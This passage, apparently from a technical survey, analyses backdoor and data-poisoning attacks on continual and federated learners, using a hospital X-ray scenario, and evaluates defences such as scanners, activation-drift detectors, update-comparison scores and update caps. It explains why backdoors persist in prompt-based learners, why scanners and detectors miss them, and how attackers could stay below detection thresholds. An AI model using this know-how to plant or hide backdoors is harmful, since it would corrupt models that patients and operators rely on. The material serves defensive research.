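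Later training does little to remove the effect, because L2P updates only the prompts it selects. If it seldom selects the trigger's prompts for later suppliers' ordinary images, training on those images leaves those prompts mostly unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues describe the backdoor as an additional task that the model retains along with the legitimate ones. They also designed the trigger for a model that would keep changing. An earlier attack that wasn't designed this way averaged only about 14% success on L2P over five bird tasks, so prompts don't preserve every backdoor.

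### Why CODA-Prompt did better over twenty tasks

Nguyen and colleagues argue that CODA-Prompt weakens the attack because its weighted sum lets clean prompts still influence how the model processes a triggered image. The weighted sum cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack succeeded 98.16% of the time on CODA-Prompt over five tasks. A long task sequence isn't enough to weaken the attack either, since it still succeeded 98.24% of the time on L2P after twenty tasks.

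Combining prompts may weaken the attack, because after twenty tasks the sum includes many more prompts from clean suppliers. The attacker had also prepared its trigger on a learner of the same kind as L2P, so the trigger was less suited to CODA-Prompt. The experiments don't separate these possible causes, and a 71% success rate is still far too high for an X-ray system.

### Checking that the poison caused the errors

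Some patterns cause errors even in models that nobody has poisoned. These patterns, called adversarial noise, exploit weaknesses the model already has. If a trigger works this way, its success rate doesn't show whether poisoned training data created a backdoor.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their triggers on learners trained without altered images. One version of the trigger fooled these clean models too, in one case 96.93% of the time. With the final version, clean L2P and DualPrompt models never predicted the attacker's class for a triggered image. This is strong evidence that the altered training images caused the errors in the poisoned models. Other backdoor tests need the same control.

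The experiment has other limits. The pattern in the test images was three times as strong as in the training images, so a person or an upload check might notice it more easily. The attacker and victim used the same type of pretrained network. HiDe-Prompt, whose network was pretrained differently, was somewhat harder to attack. All the tests involved image classification with one supplier per class. In the hospitals' case, several suppliers would send X-rays of healthy lungs, and their clean examples might weaken a backdoor that targets the healthy label.

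### False memories and other learners

Between 2020 and 2022, Umer and Polikar, at first with Dawson, published a series of backdoor attacks on continual learners that use parameter penalties or generative replay. In one effect, which they called "false memory," the model gave wrong answers about a previously learned task when the trigger appeared. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these earlier attacks were meant to lower performance on the first task, whereas their own attack makes the model classify images from any task as one chosen class.

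Two papers from 2026 study lasting backdoors in other kinds of model. *BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that classify items by their links to one another, such as research papers joined by citations. Eight ordinary attacks became less successful over 35 tasks. Li and colleagues warn that this decay creates a "false sense of security", and report that a backdoor designed to last stayed effective on four benchmarks. Their attacker controls the entire training of the first task, so the result applies more to a compromised developer than to a hospital sending images. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026) proposes a similar attack on a model that protects important parameters and trains on data from connected devices.

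Separate modules alone don't prevent backdoor attacks. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* tested a learner that adds a small module for each task and then freezes it. With 5% of each CIFAR-100 task poisoned, clean accuracy was 89.9%, but the attack succeeded 27.5% of the time.

### Filtering each task before training

The same paper adds a defence that needs no images from earlier tasks. Before training on a new task, the learner runs that task's images through a frozen pretrained network and divides each class into two groups of similar images. Images that share a trigger may form an unusually compact group. The learner sets that group aside and trains the new module on the rest, but keeps the whole class if the split looks uninformative.

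Next, the learner tries to recover the rejected images. It relabels each one and uses it only if it affects training much as a typical member of its new class does. When the finished model receives an image, it chooses the module whose stored class averages are closest to that image.

In three repeated runs, this system lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 from 27.5% to 0.08% and raised clean accuracy slightly, to 91.2%. In the paper's main comparison, which covered three attacks on three data sets, the attack success rate never exceeded 1.2%. That comparison used only one run per result, and some of its other figures vary widely. For example, the same attack on a replay method with no backdoor defence succeeded 52.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 0.84% of the time on CIFAR-100.

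All three attacks changed the labels of the poisoned images. A dog labelled as a cat looks different from the real cats even without a trigger, which helps the filter separate it. Hospital D could leave every label correct, as the attacker did in the prompt experiments, and the paper did not test its filter on that kind of attack. The paper also assumed that poison was a small part of each task, but D could corrupt half of its delivery.

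The filter might also discard honest images that form a compact group, such as X-rays from a single portable machine.

### What scanners assume

Most other defences examine the finished model or the images submitted to it. Each relies on an assumption about how a backdoor behaves.

| Method | What it looks for | What it assumes | Result on a continual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A class that a very small pattern can make the model choose | The real trigger is unusually small | Missed the attack by Nguyen and colleagues on L2P |
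| STRIP | Predictions that stay the same when other images are blended in | The trigger overrides everything else in the image | Missed the same attack |
| SentiNet | An image region that produces the same answer when copied elsewhere | The trigger occupies a distinct region | Hardly affected an attack by Guo and colleagues |
| I-BAU | Small input changes that cause errors, which it then trains the model to resist | The search finds something close to the trigger | Lowered that attack's success by only 2.2% |
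| BadActs | Unusual activity inside the model | Triggered inputs produce distinctive activity | Caught 99% of triggered inputs in Cui and colleagues' test, with 10% false alarms |

Neural Cleanse also has a problem with models with few classes. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model predict that class, then checks whether one pattern is much smaller than the others. The usual score is the distance between a pattern's size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. If five patterns have sizes of 20, 90, 95, 100 and 105, the median is 95 and the median distance is 5. The smallest pattern scores $75/(1.4826\times5)\approx10$, well above the usual threshold of 2.

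With only two classes, both sizes are equally far from the median, so each score is always $1/1.4826\approx0.67$. If the hospitals' model only distinguishes pneumonia from healthy lungs, this score can never flag a backdoor, however small the trigger is.

The false alarms from BadActs matter more when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 submitted inputs carry a trigger, a detector with these error rates would catch about ten and also flag 999 ordinary inputs. Staff would find about one real trigger for every hundred alerts, and might start to ignore the alerts.

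Another approach retrains the model without first checking for a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues tried FST, which resets the final classifier and trains it further on a small set of clean images. It reduced attack success to zero. In one setting, however, clean accuracy fell from about 62% to 40.5% with 600 stored images and to 55.3% with 1,200. FST also needs images from every task, which the hospitals have agreed not to store.

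### Why a clean scan is weak evidence

Suppose the operator puts the chance that the model contains a backdoor at 5%. If a scanner detects 60% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. But if the scanner cannot detect the kind of backdoor hospital D planted, it flags the poisoned model no more often than a clean one, and a clean result leaves the chance at 5%.

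Published detection rates for hidden triggers come from tests on particular attacks, and the operator rarely knows whether its own case matches them. Some attackers also design backdoors to evade known scanners. A scan covers only one version of the model, so the operator needs to repeat it after training on each new supplier's data. A positive result deserves investigation, but it could be a false alarm or a weakness that nobody planted.

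### What an auditor can test

An auditor can measure how well the hospitals' learner preserves a backdoor without knowing whether D has planted one. The auditor makes an isolated copy of the system, adds a simple trigger to one task, and trains the copy on the remaining tasks. After each task, the auditor records clean accuracy and the attack success rate for every hospital's images. A second copy, trained without the trigger, is the control. Because the hospitals forbid storage, the auditor has to run both copies while each supplier's images are still available.

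The auditor should repeat the test with the protection against forgetting turned down. If the backdoor then fades much faster, the protection is helping to preserve it, as it did in the language-model experiment. If the known trigger fades in both tests, this is only limited reassurance, because simple triggers often fade under training that specially designed ones survive.

If the learner uses prompts, the operator can also monitor which ones it selects for each image. Nguyen and colleagues suggest investigating inputs for which the learner repeatedly selects the same few prompts, or removing prompts it rarely selects for ordinary images, but they tested neither idea. Chest X-rays resemble one another, so the learner may also select only a few prompts for unpoisoned images. Each hospital would first need to record its normal pattern of prompt selection, which it can do by storing counts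 instead of images.

Hospitals can run some input checks themselves. STRIP blends the suspicious image with clean ones, which each hospital already has. Digital signatures could show whether anyone altered an X-ray after it left the scanner, but they would not stop a physical trigger placed in front of the scanner. Guo and colleagues used an object in the scene as the trigger in ordinary photographs, and the attack succeeded 82% to 86% of the time.

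## Detecting a poisoned task after its predecessors are gone

Rejecting a poisoned task when it arrives is easier than finding its effects in a finished model. But the operator has to judge hospital D's delivery without any images from A, B or C to compare it with. The usual check, accuracy on held-out images, can miss the poisoning. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of it in how the model changes when it trains on a task.

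### Why held-out accuracy misleads

A validation set comes from the same delivery as the training images, so it shares their faults. If hospital D blurs every pneumonia X-ray, as in the earlier example, a model that has learned only "blurred means pneumonia" scores 100% on the validation images. A larger validation set wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of accuracy on images like D's. False labels have the same effect. If D labels faint cases of pneumonia as healthy, the faint cases in the validation set carry the same wrong label, and the model scores well by repeating the mistake.

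Pawlak and colleagues found almost no difference between accuracy on validation images and on clean test images when there was no attack, so the gap they saw under attack came from the poison. In the Tiny ImageNet experiment, blurring every class lowered clean accuracy on the poisoned task, measured immediately after training, from 75.8% to 43.5%.

Even a low validation score is weak evidence of poisoning, because D's patients may be harder to diagnose. The private test sets held by hospitals A, B and C would resolve much of this uncertainty, but only while those hospitals still take part. Once they have left, the operator has only D's images and the model from before and after training on them.

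### Measuring how far a task moves the model

Pawlak and colleagues built a detector from those three things. It examines *activations*, the numbers that each layer of the network produces when it processes an image. The procedure has five steps:

1. The operator saves a copy of the model, then trains the model on the new task.
2. It runs the task's images through both versions and records the activations at each layer.
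3. It averages the activations over the images and measures the distance between the two versions' averages at each layer.
4. It adds up these distances from the first layer to the last, plots the running total, and draws a line from the first point to the last.
5. It flags the task if the angle between this line and the horizontal exceeds a threshold.

The invented figures below show the calculation for a network with five layers.

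| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest task: distance | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Honest task: running total | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Poisoned task: distance | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Poisoned task: running total | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

For the honest task, the total rises by 1.8 over four steps, which gives a slope of 0.45 and an angle of about 24 degrees. The poisoned task has a slope of 0.8 and an angle of about 39 degrees. The slope is the average distance over every layer after the first, so the detector flags any task that causes unusually large changes in the network's activations. Blurred images probably do this because they look unlike anything the network has learned from.

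To set the threshold, the operator picks an early task that it believes is clean and trains on it several times with different random seeds. The threshold is the highest of the resulting angles or some other summary of them. Pawlak and colleagues chose the second task because it had ten classes, like the later ones, whereas the first had 50.

This makes the method depend on one trusted supplier. If that supplier's task were poisoned, the threshold would probably be too high and later attacks could go undetected. The operator also has to keep the supplier's images until the repeated training runs finish.

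### How many attacks the detector caught

The tests used ten-class tasks from CIFAR-100, with blur as the poison. According to the paper's main text, 92% of the test tasks were clean and 8% were poisoned, but the detailed results in the appendix do not fit that mixture. The detection rates differ by multiples of five percentage points, which suggests 20 poisoned tasks, and the 97.8% accuracy on clean tasks matches 44 correct out of 45. A set of 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks also reproduces the overall accuracy figures, so the counts below assume that split.

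| Threshold | Attacks on all classes caught, of 20 | Attacks on half the classes caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 45 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest angle | 16 | 12 | 1 |
| 90th percentile of the angles | 17 | 14 | 1 |
| Highest angle minus the interquartile range | 19 | 14 | 4 |
| 75th percentile of the angles | 19 | 16 | 9 |

The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the angles. With the highest angle as the threshold, the detector correctly classified 92.3% of tasks in the test with all-class attacks and 86.2% in the test with half-class attacks. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 69.2% in either test.

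Detection was weaker against the half-class attack, and eight of the 20 cases went undetected. Half of the images in such a task are unchanged, so the average activations probably move less. Yet this attack did more harm to later suppliers on CIFAR-100.

These counts are too small to estimate the rates precisely. If the tasks were independent, catching 12 of 20 would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 36% to 81%, and one false alarm in 45 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost zero to about 12%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the tasks come from repeated random splits of one image collection and the poisoned task was always fourth in its sequence. Pawlak and colleagues found that the 90th percentile worked best as a threshold, but they compared thresholds on the same tasks they used to report results, which tends to overstate how well the best one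 performs.

### How many alarms would be false

About 31% of the tasks in the test set were poisoned. An operator would hope for a much lower share, and as with BadActs, false alarms matter more when attacks are rare. The table applies the detection rate for all-class attacks (16 of 20) and the false-alarm rate (1 of 45) to 1,000 tasks.

| Share of tasks poisoned | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy with no alarms at all |
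|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31%, as in the test | 246 | 15 | 6% | 92.3% | 69.2% |
| 8% | 64 | 20 | 24% | 96.4% | 92.0% |
| 1% | 8 | 22 | 73% | 97.6% | 99.0% |

If 1% of tasks are poisoned, almost three quarters of the tasks the detector flags come from honest suppliers. A detector that flagged nothing would then be more accurate than this one, so accuracy is a poor way to judge detectors of rare events. Operators should ask how many attacks a detector catches and how many honest tasks it flags.

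Suppose that, of the five hospitals, A's task sets the threshold and the other four are honest. The chance of wrongly flagging at least one of those four is about 9% with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 45, and 59% with the 75th-percentile threshold. These figures also assume that honest hospitals resemble one another as closely as random groups of CIFAR-100 classes do.

Pawlak and colleagues' framework automatically skips a flagged task and restores the saved model before continuing. That would be reasonable for one task among thousands, but harsh when the task is a hospital's entire contribution.

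### When no penalty can guarantee success

The detector has no proven limit on how much poison it can miss. Hu and Duan instead ask which attacks a learner could ever withstand. The table restates their results for learners that penalise parameter changes and gives the reason for each.

| Attack | Can the learner's excess error shrink to zero? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of tasks, changes of any size, shifted or not | Yes, with a detector | The learner can afford to discard a few suspicious tasks |
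| A fixed fraction of tasks, bounded noise without a shift | Yes | The noise averages out |
| A fixed fraction of tasks, shifted | No guarantee | A repeated shift can look like a real pattern |
| A fixed fraction of tasks, unbounded noise without a shift | No guarantee | The noise grows as fast as averaging can reduce it |

The proof of the two negative results needs only one parameter. Suppose the correct value is 10, the learner starts at 0, and each task supplies a noisy measurement $y_t$. A learner that penalises change moves part of the way towards each measurement:

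$$w_t = c_t\,w_{t-1} + (1-c_t)\,y_t .$$

The number $c_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and a stronger penalty makes it larger. If the attacker adds 2 to every measurement, the measurements centre on 12. With $c_t=0.5$, the learner's average estimate after successive tasks is then 6, 9 and 10.5, and it eventually settles at 12.

A much stronger penalty could stop the estimate from reaching 12. But it would also hold the estimate partway back toward its starting value, so the learner would never reach the correct answer even if every measurement were honest. The measurements look the same whether the true value is 10 and the attacker adds 2, or the true value is 12 and everyone is honest.

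If the attacker can add unbounded noise, longer training may not average it out. Averaging $T$ measurements divides the variance of their noise by $T$ at best, so an attacker who uses noise with a variance of 100 over 100 tasks, or 1,000 over 1,000 tasks, keeps the variance of the average at 1 or more.

In the abstract of their 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Hu and Duan write that no defence succeeds against an attacker who poisons a fixed proportion of tasks in these ways. Their theorem is narrower, stating only that for some problems no penalty can guarantee convergence, and every task is poisoned in the examples used to prove it. If only every fifth measurement were shifted by 2, a plain average would settle at 10.4. A learner that could recognise the shifted measurements might do better, though the proof does not establish by how much.

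### Comparing one update with the next

For attacks on only a few tasks, Hu and Duan propose a detector based on consecutive updates. One large change in the parameters is not enough to identify a poisoned task, because an honest task can also cause one when it repairs damage from an earlier attack. The operator would then blame the wrong supplier.

In the following example, the model has one parameter, which starts at 1. Training on each task moves the parameter halfway to the value that best fits that task's data. The second task is poisoned, and nobody intervenes.

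| Task | Task's own best value | Parameter after training | Change | Hu and Duan's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| 2, poisoned | 9 | 5 | +4 | 8 |
| 3, honest | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 |
| 4, honest | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5, honest | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The parameter keeps moving for several tasks after the attack, so a rule based on the size of the change might flag task 4 or 5. The score falls to zero as soon as two honest tasks arrive in a row. Its general form is

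$$d_t = \big\lVert D^1_t\,(w_t-w_{t-1}) - D^2_t\,(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2}) \big\rVert ,$$

where $w_t$ holds the parameters after task $t$. The learner calculates the matrices $D^1_t$ and $D^2_t$ from the penalties and from how sharply each task's loss curves, and chooses them so that the influence of the older model $w_{t-2}$ cancels out. In the example they equal 2 and 1. The score for task 4 is therefore $|2(-1)-(-2)|=0$, which is the distance between the best values for tasks 3 and 4.

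A high score shows that two consecutive tasks disagree, but not which one is poisoned. Tasks 2 and 3 both score 8 in the table, although the newer task is poisoned in one case and the older task in the other. Hu and Duan's algorithm therefore discards both tasks in the pair and returns to $w_{t-2}$. A low score for the previous pair would suggest that the newer task is poisoned, but would not prove it. The score covers only the directions in which both tasks' data provide information, so the previous comparison might have missed poison in the older task.

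If the algorithm flagged hospital D, it would also discard what the model had learned from hospital C. C's images would already be gone, so the operator could recover that learning only by restoring a saved model or asking C to resend the images.

The detector stores no images, only recent models, penalties and measurements of curvature. For a model with $p$ parameters, the full version adds $3p^2+2p$ numbers, or about three trillion when $p$ is a million, so a practical system has to approximate. Keeping only the diagonal of each matrix, as EWC does, makes storage grow in proportion to $p$ but ignores how parameters interact.

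### What the error bound allows

Hu and Duan prove their guarantee for a linear model, using a threshold that limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole sequence to $\epsilon$. If the learner discards every task pair above the threshold, the error due to the attack is at most of the order of

$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T},$$

where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks and $T$ the total number of tasks. The bound also has a term for ordinary measurement noise, which shrinks as honest tasks accumulate.

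The bound is the product of three factors. The threshold lets an undetected attack distort its own task by a squared amount of up to about $T/\epsilon$. Each task has a weight of roughly $1/T$ in the final model, which contributes a factor of $1/T^2$ to the squared error. In the worst case, all $K$ undetected attacks distort the model in the same direction, which multiplies the squared error by $K^2$.

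With $T=100$ and the same $\epsilon$, two poisoned tasks give $K^2/T = 4/100 = 0.04$, and ten give $100/100 = 1$. Five times as many poisoned tasks make the bound 25 times higher, and $T$ would have to rise to 2,500 to bring it back to 0.04. The formula leaves out constants that depend on the data, so these numbers show only how quickly the guarantee weakens, not the error rates.

The guarantee also requires $K$ to stay fixed as the sequence grows. If an attacker poisons a tenth of all tasks, the value rises from 1 at 100 tasks to 10 at 1,000, so the bound gets worse with more training. Hu and Duan allow $K$ to grow, but more slowly than $T$, if extreme values are rare in the ordinary noise.

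The proven threshold is very lenient. It equals $\sqrt{T/\epsilon}$ times the typical size of an honest score, which is about 45 times for $T = 100$ tasks and a false-alarm probability of $\epsilon = 0.05$. Hu and Duan derive a tighter threshold for well-behaved noise, but their CIFAR-10 test used a simpler rule that the proof does not cover. It flagged any score above 2.5 times the average of the previous five. Five hospitals delivering once each would produce only four scores, too few to establish what is normal.

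### Damping the most sensitive directions

Discarding tasks does not help if every task might be poisoned. Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalty to reduce the damage from noise that is frequent but bounded and averages to zero.

A model is easiest to disturb where its data say least. Let $s$ measure how much a task's data reveal about one direction in the parameter space, and let $a$ be the fraction of the distance that the model moves towards the task's best value in that direction. Noise with variance $M$ then adds

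$$\frac{M a^2}{s}$$

to the squared error. Suppose $s$ is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. If the model moves all the way in both, the same noise adds $0.01M$ in the first direction and $M$ in the second, so the attacker would put all of it into the second. If the model moves only a tenth of the way in the second direction, the noise adds $0.01M$ there too, and the attacker gains nothing by choosing it.

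The defence slows learning. In this example, the model would close only a tenth of the remaining gap in the second direction with each task. Hu and Duan's formula balances this delay against the expected damage, and it requires an upper limit on the attacker's noise as an input. If such a direction corresponded to a rare lung disease with few examples in each delivery, the model would learn that disease more slowly even when every hospital was honest.

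The method is proven to outperform an EWC-style penalty only in a special case, where the same directions remain the most vulnerable throughout. The error due to the attack falls in proportion to $1/T$ with either method, so the improvement makes the error smaller at each stage but doesn't change its long-run rate of decline.

### The test with ten poisoned tasks in 100

To test the update comparison, Hu and Duan split the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks of 500 random images. They poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks and measured accuracy on the full clean test set after every task. For CIFAR-100, they trained only a linear classifier on the output of a frozen pretrained vision transformer, a setup close to the theory. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch.

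The detector found all the attacks in both experiments, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of a run without attacks. EWC alone and iCaRL, a method that replays stored examples, both improved more slowly, although iCaRL did better than EWC because its stored images were clean.

The CIFAR-100 run shows another limit of accuracy as a warning sign. This time the test images were clean and covered every class, yet accuracy under attack stayed fairly steady, with no clear change when a poisoned task arrived, whereas the detection score jumped. The frozen network probably helped keep accuracy steady, because the attack could not damage the features the network had already learned.

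A detector that catches every attack can still discard honest tasks. If ten attacks are well separated and each detection discards two tasks, the learner loses 20 tasks, ten of them honest. This matters little when there are 100 interchangeable tasks. The paper is inconsistent about what its CIFAR-10 test discarded. The algorithm goes back two tasks, but in the description of the experiment, the model returns to the checkpoint before the current one.

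In a second experiment, the attacker added noise to all 100 CIFAR-100 tasks. The damping defence was more accurate than EWC, and both were much more accurate than iCaRL. Hu and Duan attribute iCaRL's low accuracy to its lack of a penalty, which left the most sensitive directions exposed. Stored examples therefore helped against a few shifted tasks but did not protect the learner from noise in every task. In a smaller simulation with eight parameters and ten tasks, repeated 500 times, the damping defence also reduced error faster than the EWC-style penalty.

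### Honest suppliers whose data differ

The guarantee for the update comparison depends on three assumptions that the hospitals would struggle to meet: the model is linear, the attacker alters only the labels, and every task has the same correct parameters.

A linear model describes a classifier trained on top of a frozen network fairly well, but it is a rougher description when the whole network is trained. The CIFAR-10 result is encouraging on this point, though it involves one small network. The restriction to labels also seems less serious in practice, since the detector still worked when the CIFAR-100 attack altered the inputs. However, that attack was not a demanding test, because it added the same constant to every feature of every image in the task. An operator could probably have noticed it by comparing average features between tasks, without training anything.

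The most important assumption is that all tasks share the same correct model. In Hu and Duan's general formula, the score includes any poison as well as the difference that would exist between two tasks' best models without it. The linear theory sets this difference to zero, and the experiments keep it small because their tasks are random portions of one image collection, which are nearly alike.

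Hospitals' datasets are not random portions of one collection, so the algorithm can discard an honest hospital's data and accept a malicious one's. Suppose the best values for A, B and C are 1.0, 1.4 and 0.9. With the same halfway updates as before, the first two scores are 0.4 and 0.5, and a threshold of 2.5 times their average is about 1.1. If D is an honest children's hospital whose best value is 2.4, its score is 1.5, and the algorithm discards both C and D. If D is instead a malicious adult hospital that alters its data so that its best value is 1.9, its score is 1.0 and it passes. Raising the threshold enough to admit the children's hospital would also admit larger attacks.

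Pawlak and colleagues' detector has the same difficulty. A threshold based on one hospital's scanner and patients is a poor guide to how far an honest hospital with different equipment should move the activations. Their clean test tasks were more varied than Hu and Duan's because they contained different classes, but all the photographs came from the same collection.

This is a general problem in the theory of continual learning. In *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026) describe variation in the data from task to task as its central challenge, and argue that progress requires understanding how the tasks depend on one another. The hospitals have some of this understanding, because they know which sites treat children, which scanners each site uses and which diagnostic rules each follows. They could use it to predict which honest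 contributions should stand out.

If D delivered repeatedly, the operator could also compare each new delivery with D's earlier ones. This would catch a sudden change, perhaps from an intruder or a faulty scanner, but would miss a hospital that had been dishonest from the start.

An attacker who knows about the detector could also aim to stay just below its threshold. Pawlak and colleagues tested ordinary blur that was not designed to evade detection. Hu and Duan's theory addresses this better because it assumes the attacker knows the current model and data, and it puts a limit on the harm from whatever goes undetected. Research on provable protection has mostly assumed instead that the attacker alters the data once, before training begins, as Park, Fazel and Dvijotham note in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*.

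Both detectors run after the model has trained on a task, when the operator may be about to delete the images. The hospitals' agreement should let the operator keep each delivery until the check is complete and, if the task is flagged, until an independent radiologist has examined a sample. For Hu and Duan's method, that means keeping C's images until the model has trained on D's. Otherwise the operator may learn that C and D disagree only after deleting C's images.

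## Judging what one participant can do to a federated model

In the attacks described so far, hospital D alone trained the model for a whole task. In a federation, its update arrives with everyone else's. Plain averaging does not guarantee that the honest majority will dilute that update, because it puts no limit on an update's size.

### One update against nine

Suppose the federation has grown to ten hospitals of equal size, so each update has a weight of 0.1. Nine honest hospitals each send +0.1 for some parameter. If the tenth sends −0.1, the parameter still rises, by 0.08. If it sends −10, the parameter falls by 0.91, and the hospital could send −1,000 just as easily.

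Changing the weights does not help. In *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that no linear combination of the updates tolerates even one participant who can send anything. Suppose the server computes

$$\lambda_1\Delta_1+\lambda_2\Delta_2+\dots+\lambda_K\Delta_K ,$$

with fixed weights $\lambda_k$, none of them zero. Whatever the first $K-1$ terms add up to, some value of $\Delta_K$ makes the total equal any result the last participant wants. To hit an exact target, the attacker must know the other updates, which is rarely realistic, but it can wreck the model without knowing them. The proof does not cover rules that compare the updates before deciding how to combine them.

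A simple precaution is to shrink any update longer than a cap $C$ to length $C$. One of ten equal participants can then contribute at most $C/10$ to the average in each round. With $C=1$ that limit is 0.1, but an attacker who pushes in the same direction every round can contribute up to 5 in total over 50 rounds.

Whether the attacker's updates add up depends on the honest hospitals. Suppose the best value of the parameter for all their images is 0, and each honest update closes half the remaining gap. If the attacker sends +1 every round, the parameter settles at about 0.22, where the nine honest updates cancel the attacker's. If the attacker instead targets a parameter that doesn't affect how the model handles the honest hospitals' images, their updates don't change it, and it reaches 5 after 50 rounds and 10 after 100. Backdoors benefit from this second case because honest X-rays don't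 contain the trigger.

In a federation of five participants, the attacker's weight doubles. The contested parameter would settle at 0.5, and the uncontested one would reach 10 after 50 rounds.

### When participants change tasks at different times

Malicious updates are harder to detect in federated continual learning because honest updates often differ from one another. Hospital B may replace its scanners in March and hospital C in October, and each will send unusual updates for a while. *Federated Continual Learning as a Distributed Drift-Plus-Penalty Control Problem*, a 2026 paper on limiting forgetting, notes that uneven data makes honest updates diverge, which destabilises the shared model and worsens its forgetting.

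The participants may also change over time. Khademi Nori, Kim and Wang (2025), in *Federated Class-Incremental Learning*, study federations whose membership changes as new tasks arrive. *Task Relevance-Driven Prompt Expansion for Federated Continual Learning* (2026) assumes that newcomers may join at any task, and that nobody knows in advance how many tasks there will be or when they will arrive. The server then has little history for judging a new participant.

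The way a federated model handles change can itself give an attacker influence. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026), a participant that detects a lasting rise in its forecast errors alerts the server, which then starts a training round with everyone. Averaging only the participants whose data had changed could pull the model too far towards a local change and harm the rest. It would also make false reports dangerous, because one of ten hospitals could falsely report a change and supply the entire average. Including all ten cuts that hospital's weight to a tenth, but it could still decide when a round takes place.

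Timing also makes it harder to trace harm to its source. Hospital D might contribute to one task and leave before anyone tests the next. An honest hospital that returns after a year away might pull the model back towards old scanners and diagnostic rules, which would look much like an attempt to make it forget the new ones.

### Attacks on federated continual learners

Trinh (2023) tested such attacks directly in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Tailoring Attacks To Federated Continual Learning Models*. The targets were FedWeIT and a federated version of EWC, in which participants train with the EWC penalty and the server averages the results. The experiments split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes, with ten training rounds per task. All participants had similar data and followed the same task order. A fifth of them were malicious, and the server used no defence.

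The table shows how much higher accuracy was, in relative terms, without the attack than with it, averaged over all rounds. For example, a figure of 35% could mean an accuracy of 27% without the attack and 20% with it.

| What the malicious participants did | FedWeIT | Federated EWC |
|---|---|---|
| Sent random noise | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Trained on wrong labels | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Trained on a different task from the one they claimed | 10.2% | 15.1% |
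| Learned the current task while pushing the model to forget the previous one | 9.3% | 12.9% |
| Reversed the direction of their updates | 29.7% | 22.0% |
| Pushed the model away from all earlier tasks | 35.2% | 24.7% |

Wrong labels did barely more harm than noise. Trinh suggests that the random relabelling pushed the model towards a different goal in each task, so the effects never built up. Training on the wrong task misled the model more consistently. In one variant, the malicious participants always trained on the last task in the sequence. When the model reached that task, accuracy was higher than without them, so an operator who tested only then might have thought they were helping.

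Reversed updates did the most damage, but Trinh expects even basic defences to reject them. The attack that combined learning with forgetting would be harder to spot. With one malicious participant among five, the difference between its updates and the honest ones was 41.7% of the difference for updates trained on the wrong task. Trinh did not test whether this attack would get past a defence.

The backdoor attack was weak. By the end, triggered images produced the attacker's chosen label only 9.9% of the time with FedWeIT and 9.7% with federated EWC. Trinh considers the attack effective because clean accuracy was even lower, at 4.3% and 5.3%, but models that inaccurate have forgotten almost everything. The attack did not cause this, since it hardly changed accuracy. At such low accuracy, even a 15% relative difference is less than one percentage point, so the thesis is better evidence about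 which attacks do more harm than about how much harm to expect.

In a newer experiment, *Safe-FCL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on four safety-related tasks in turn, with 100 rounds for each. Three of the ten participants were malicious, and the server drew three participants at random for every round. Such a draw includes at least one malicious participant about 71% of the time and a malicious majority about 18% of the time.

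Averaged over the four tasks, the final model scored 53.8% on a rule-based measure of safety with plain averaging and 92.5% with the defence that Ma and colleagues propose. The comparison does not include a run without attackers, so it does not show how much the attackers lowered the score under plain averaging.

The scores also changed sharply from task to task. With one of the older defences, the model scored 92.1% on the first task after training on the second, 47.6% after the third and 92.5% after the fourth. An auditor testing after the third task would have reached the opposite conclusion from one testing after the fourth. Average scores fell after the third task under every method, including plain averaging, so the third task may have partly caused the drop.

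### How many participants, or how much of the data

In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) varied the number of attackers from none to all. Both work for Indigma, which develops federated-learning software, and they prepared the experiments for a summer school in October 2026. They first trained an image model centrally to recognise ten kinds of simple sketch. Ten participants with uneven data then adapted only its final layer over 50 rounds, with all ten taking part in every round.

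In one attack, malicious participants labelled all their circles as doughnuts. In the other, they added a small pattern to a fifth of their training images and labelled those as doughnuts. The attackers followed the protocol apart from altering their data.

| Malicious participants | Share of all circles mislabelled | Circles taken for doughnuts | Share of all images with the trigger | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy with the backdoor |
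|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 97.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 21.9% | 97.3% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 10.0% | 31.3% | 97.1% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 20.0% | 54.7% | 96.8% |

One malicious participant had almost no effect on the model. False labels made no measurable difference, and the trigger caused the model to misclassify about 14 more of the 4,500 test images than it would have without an attack.

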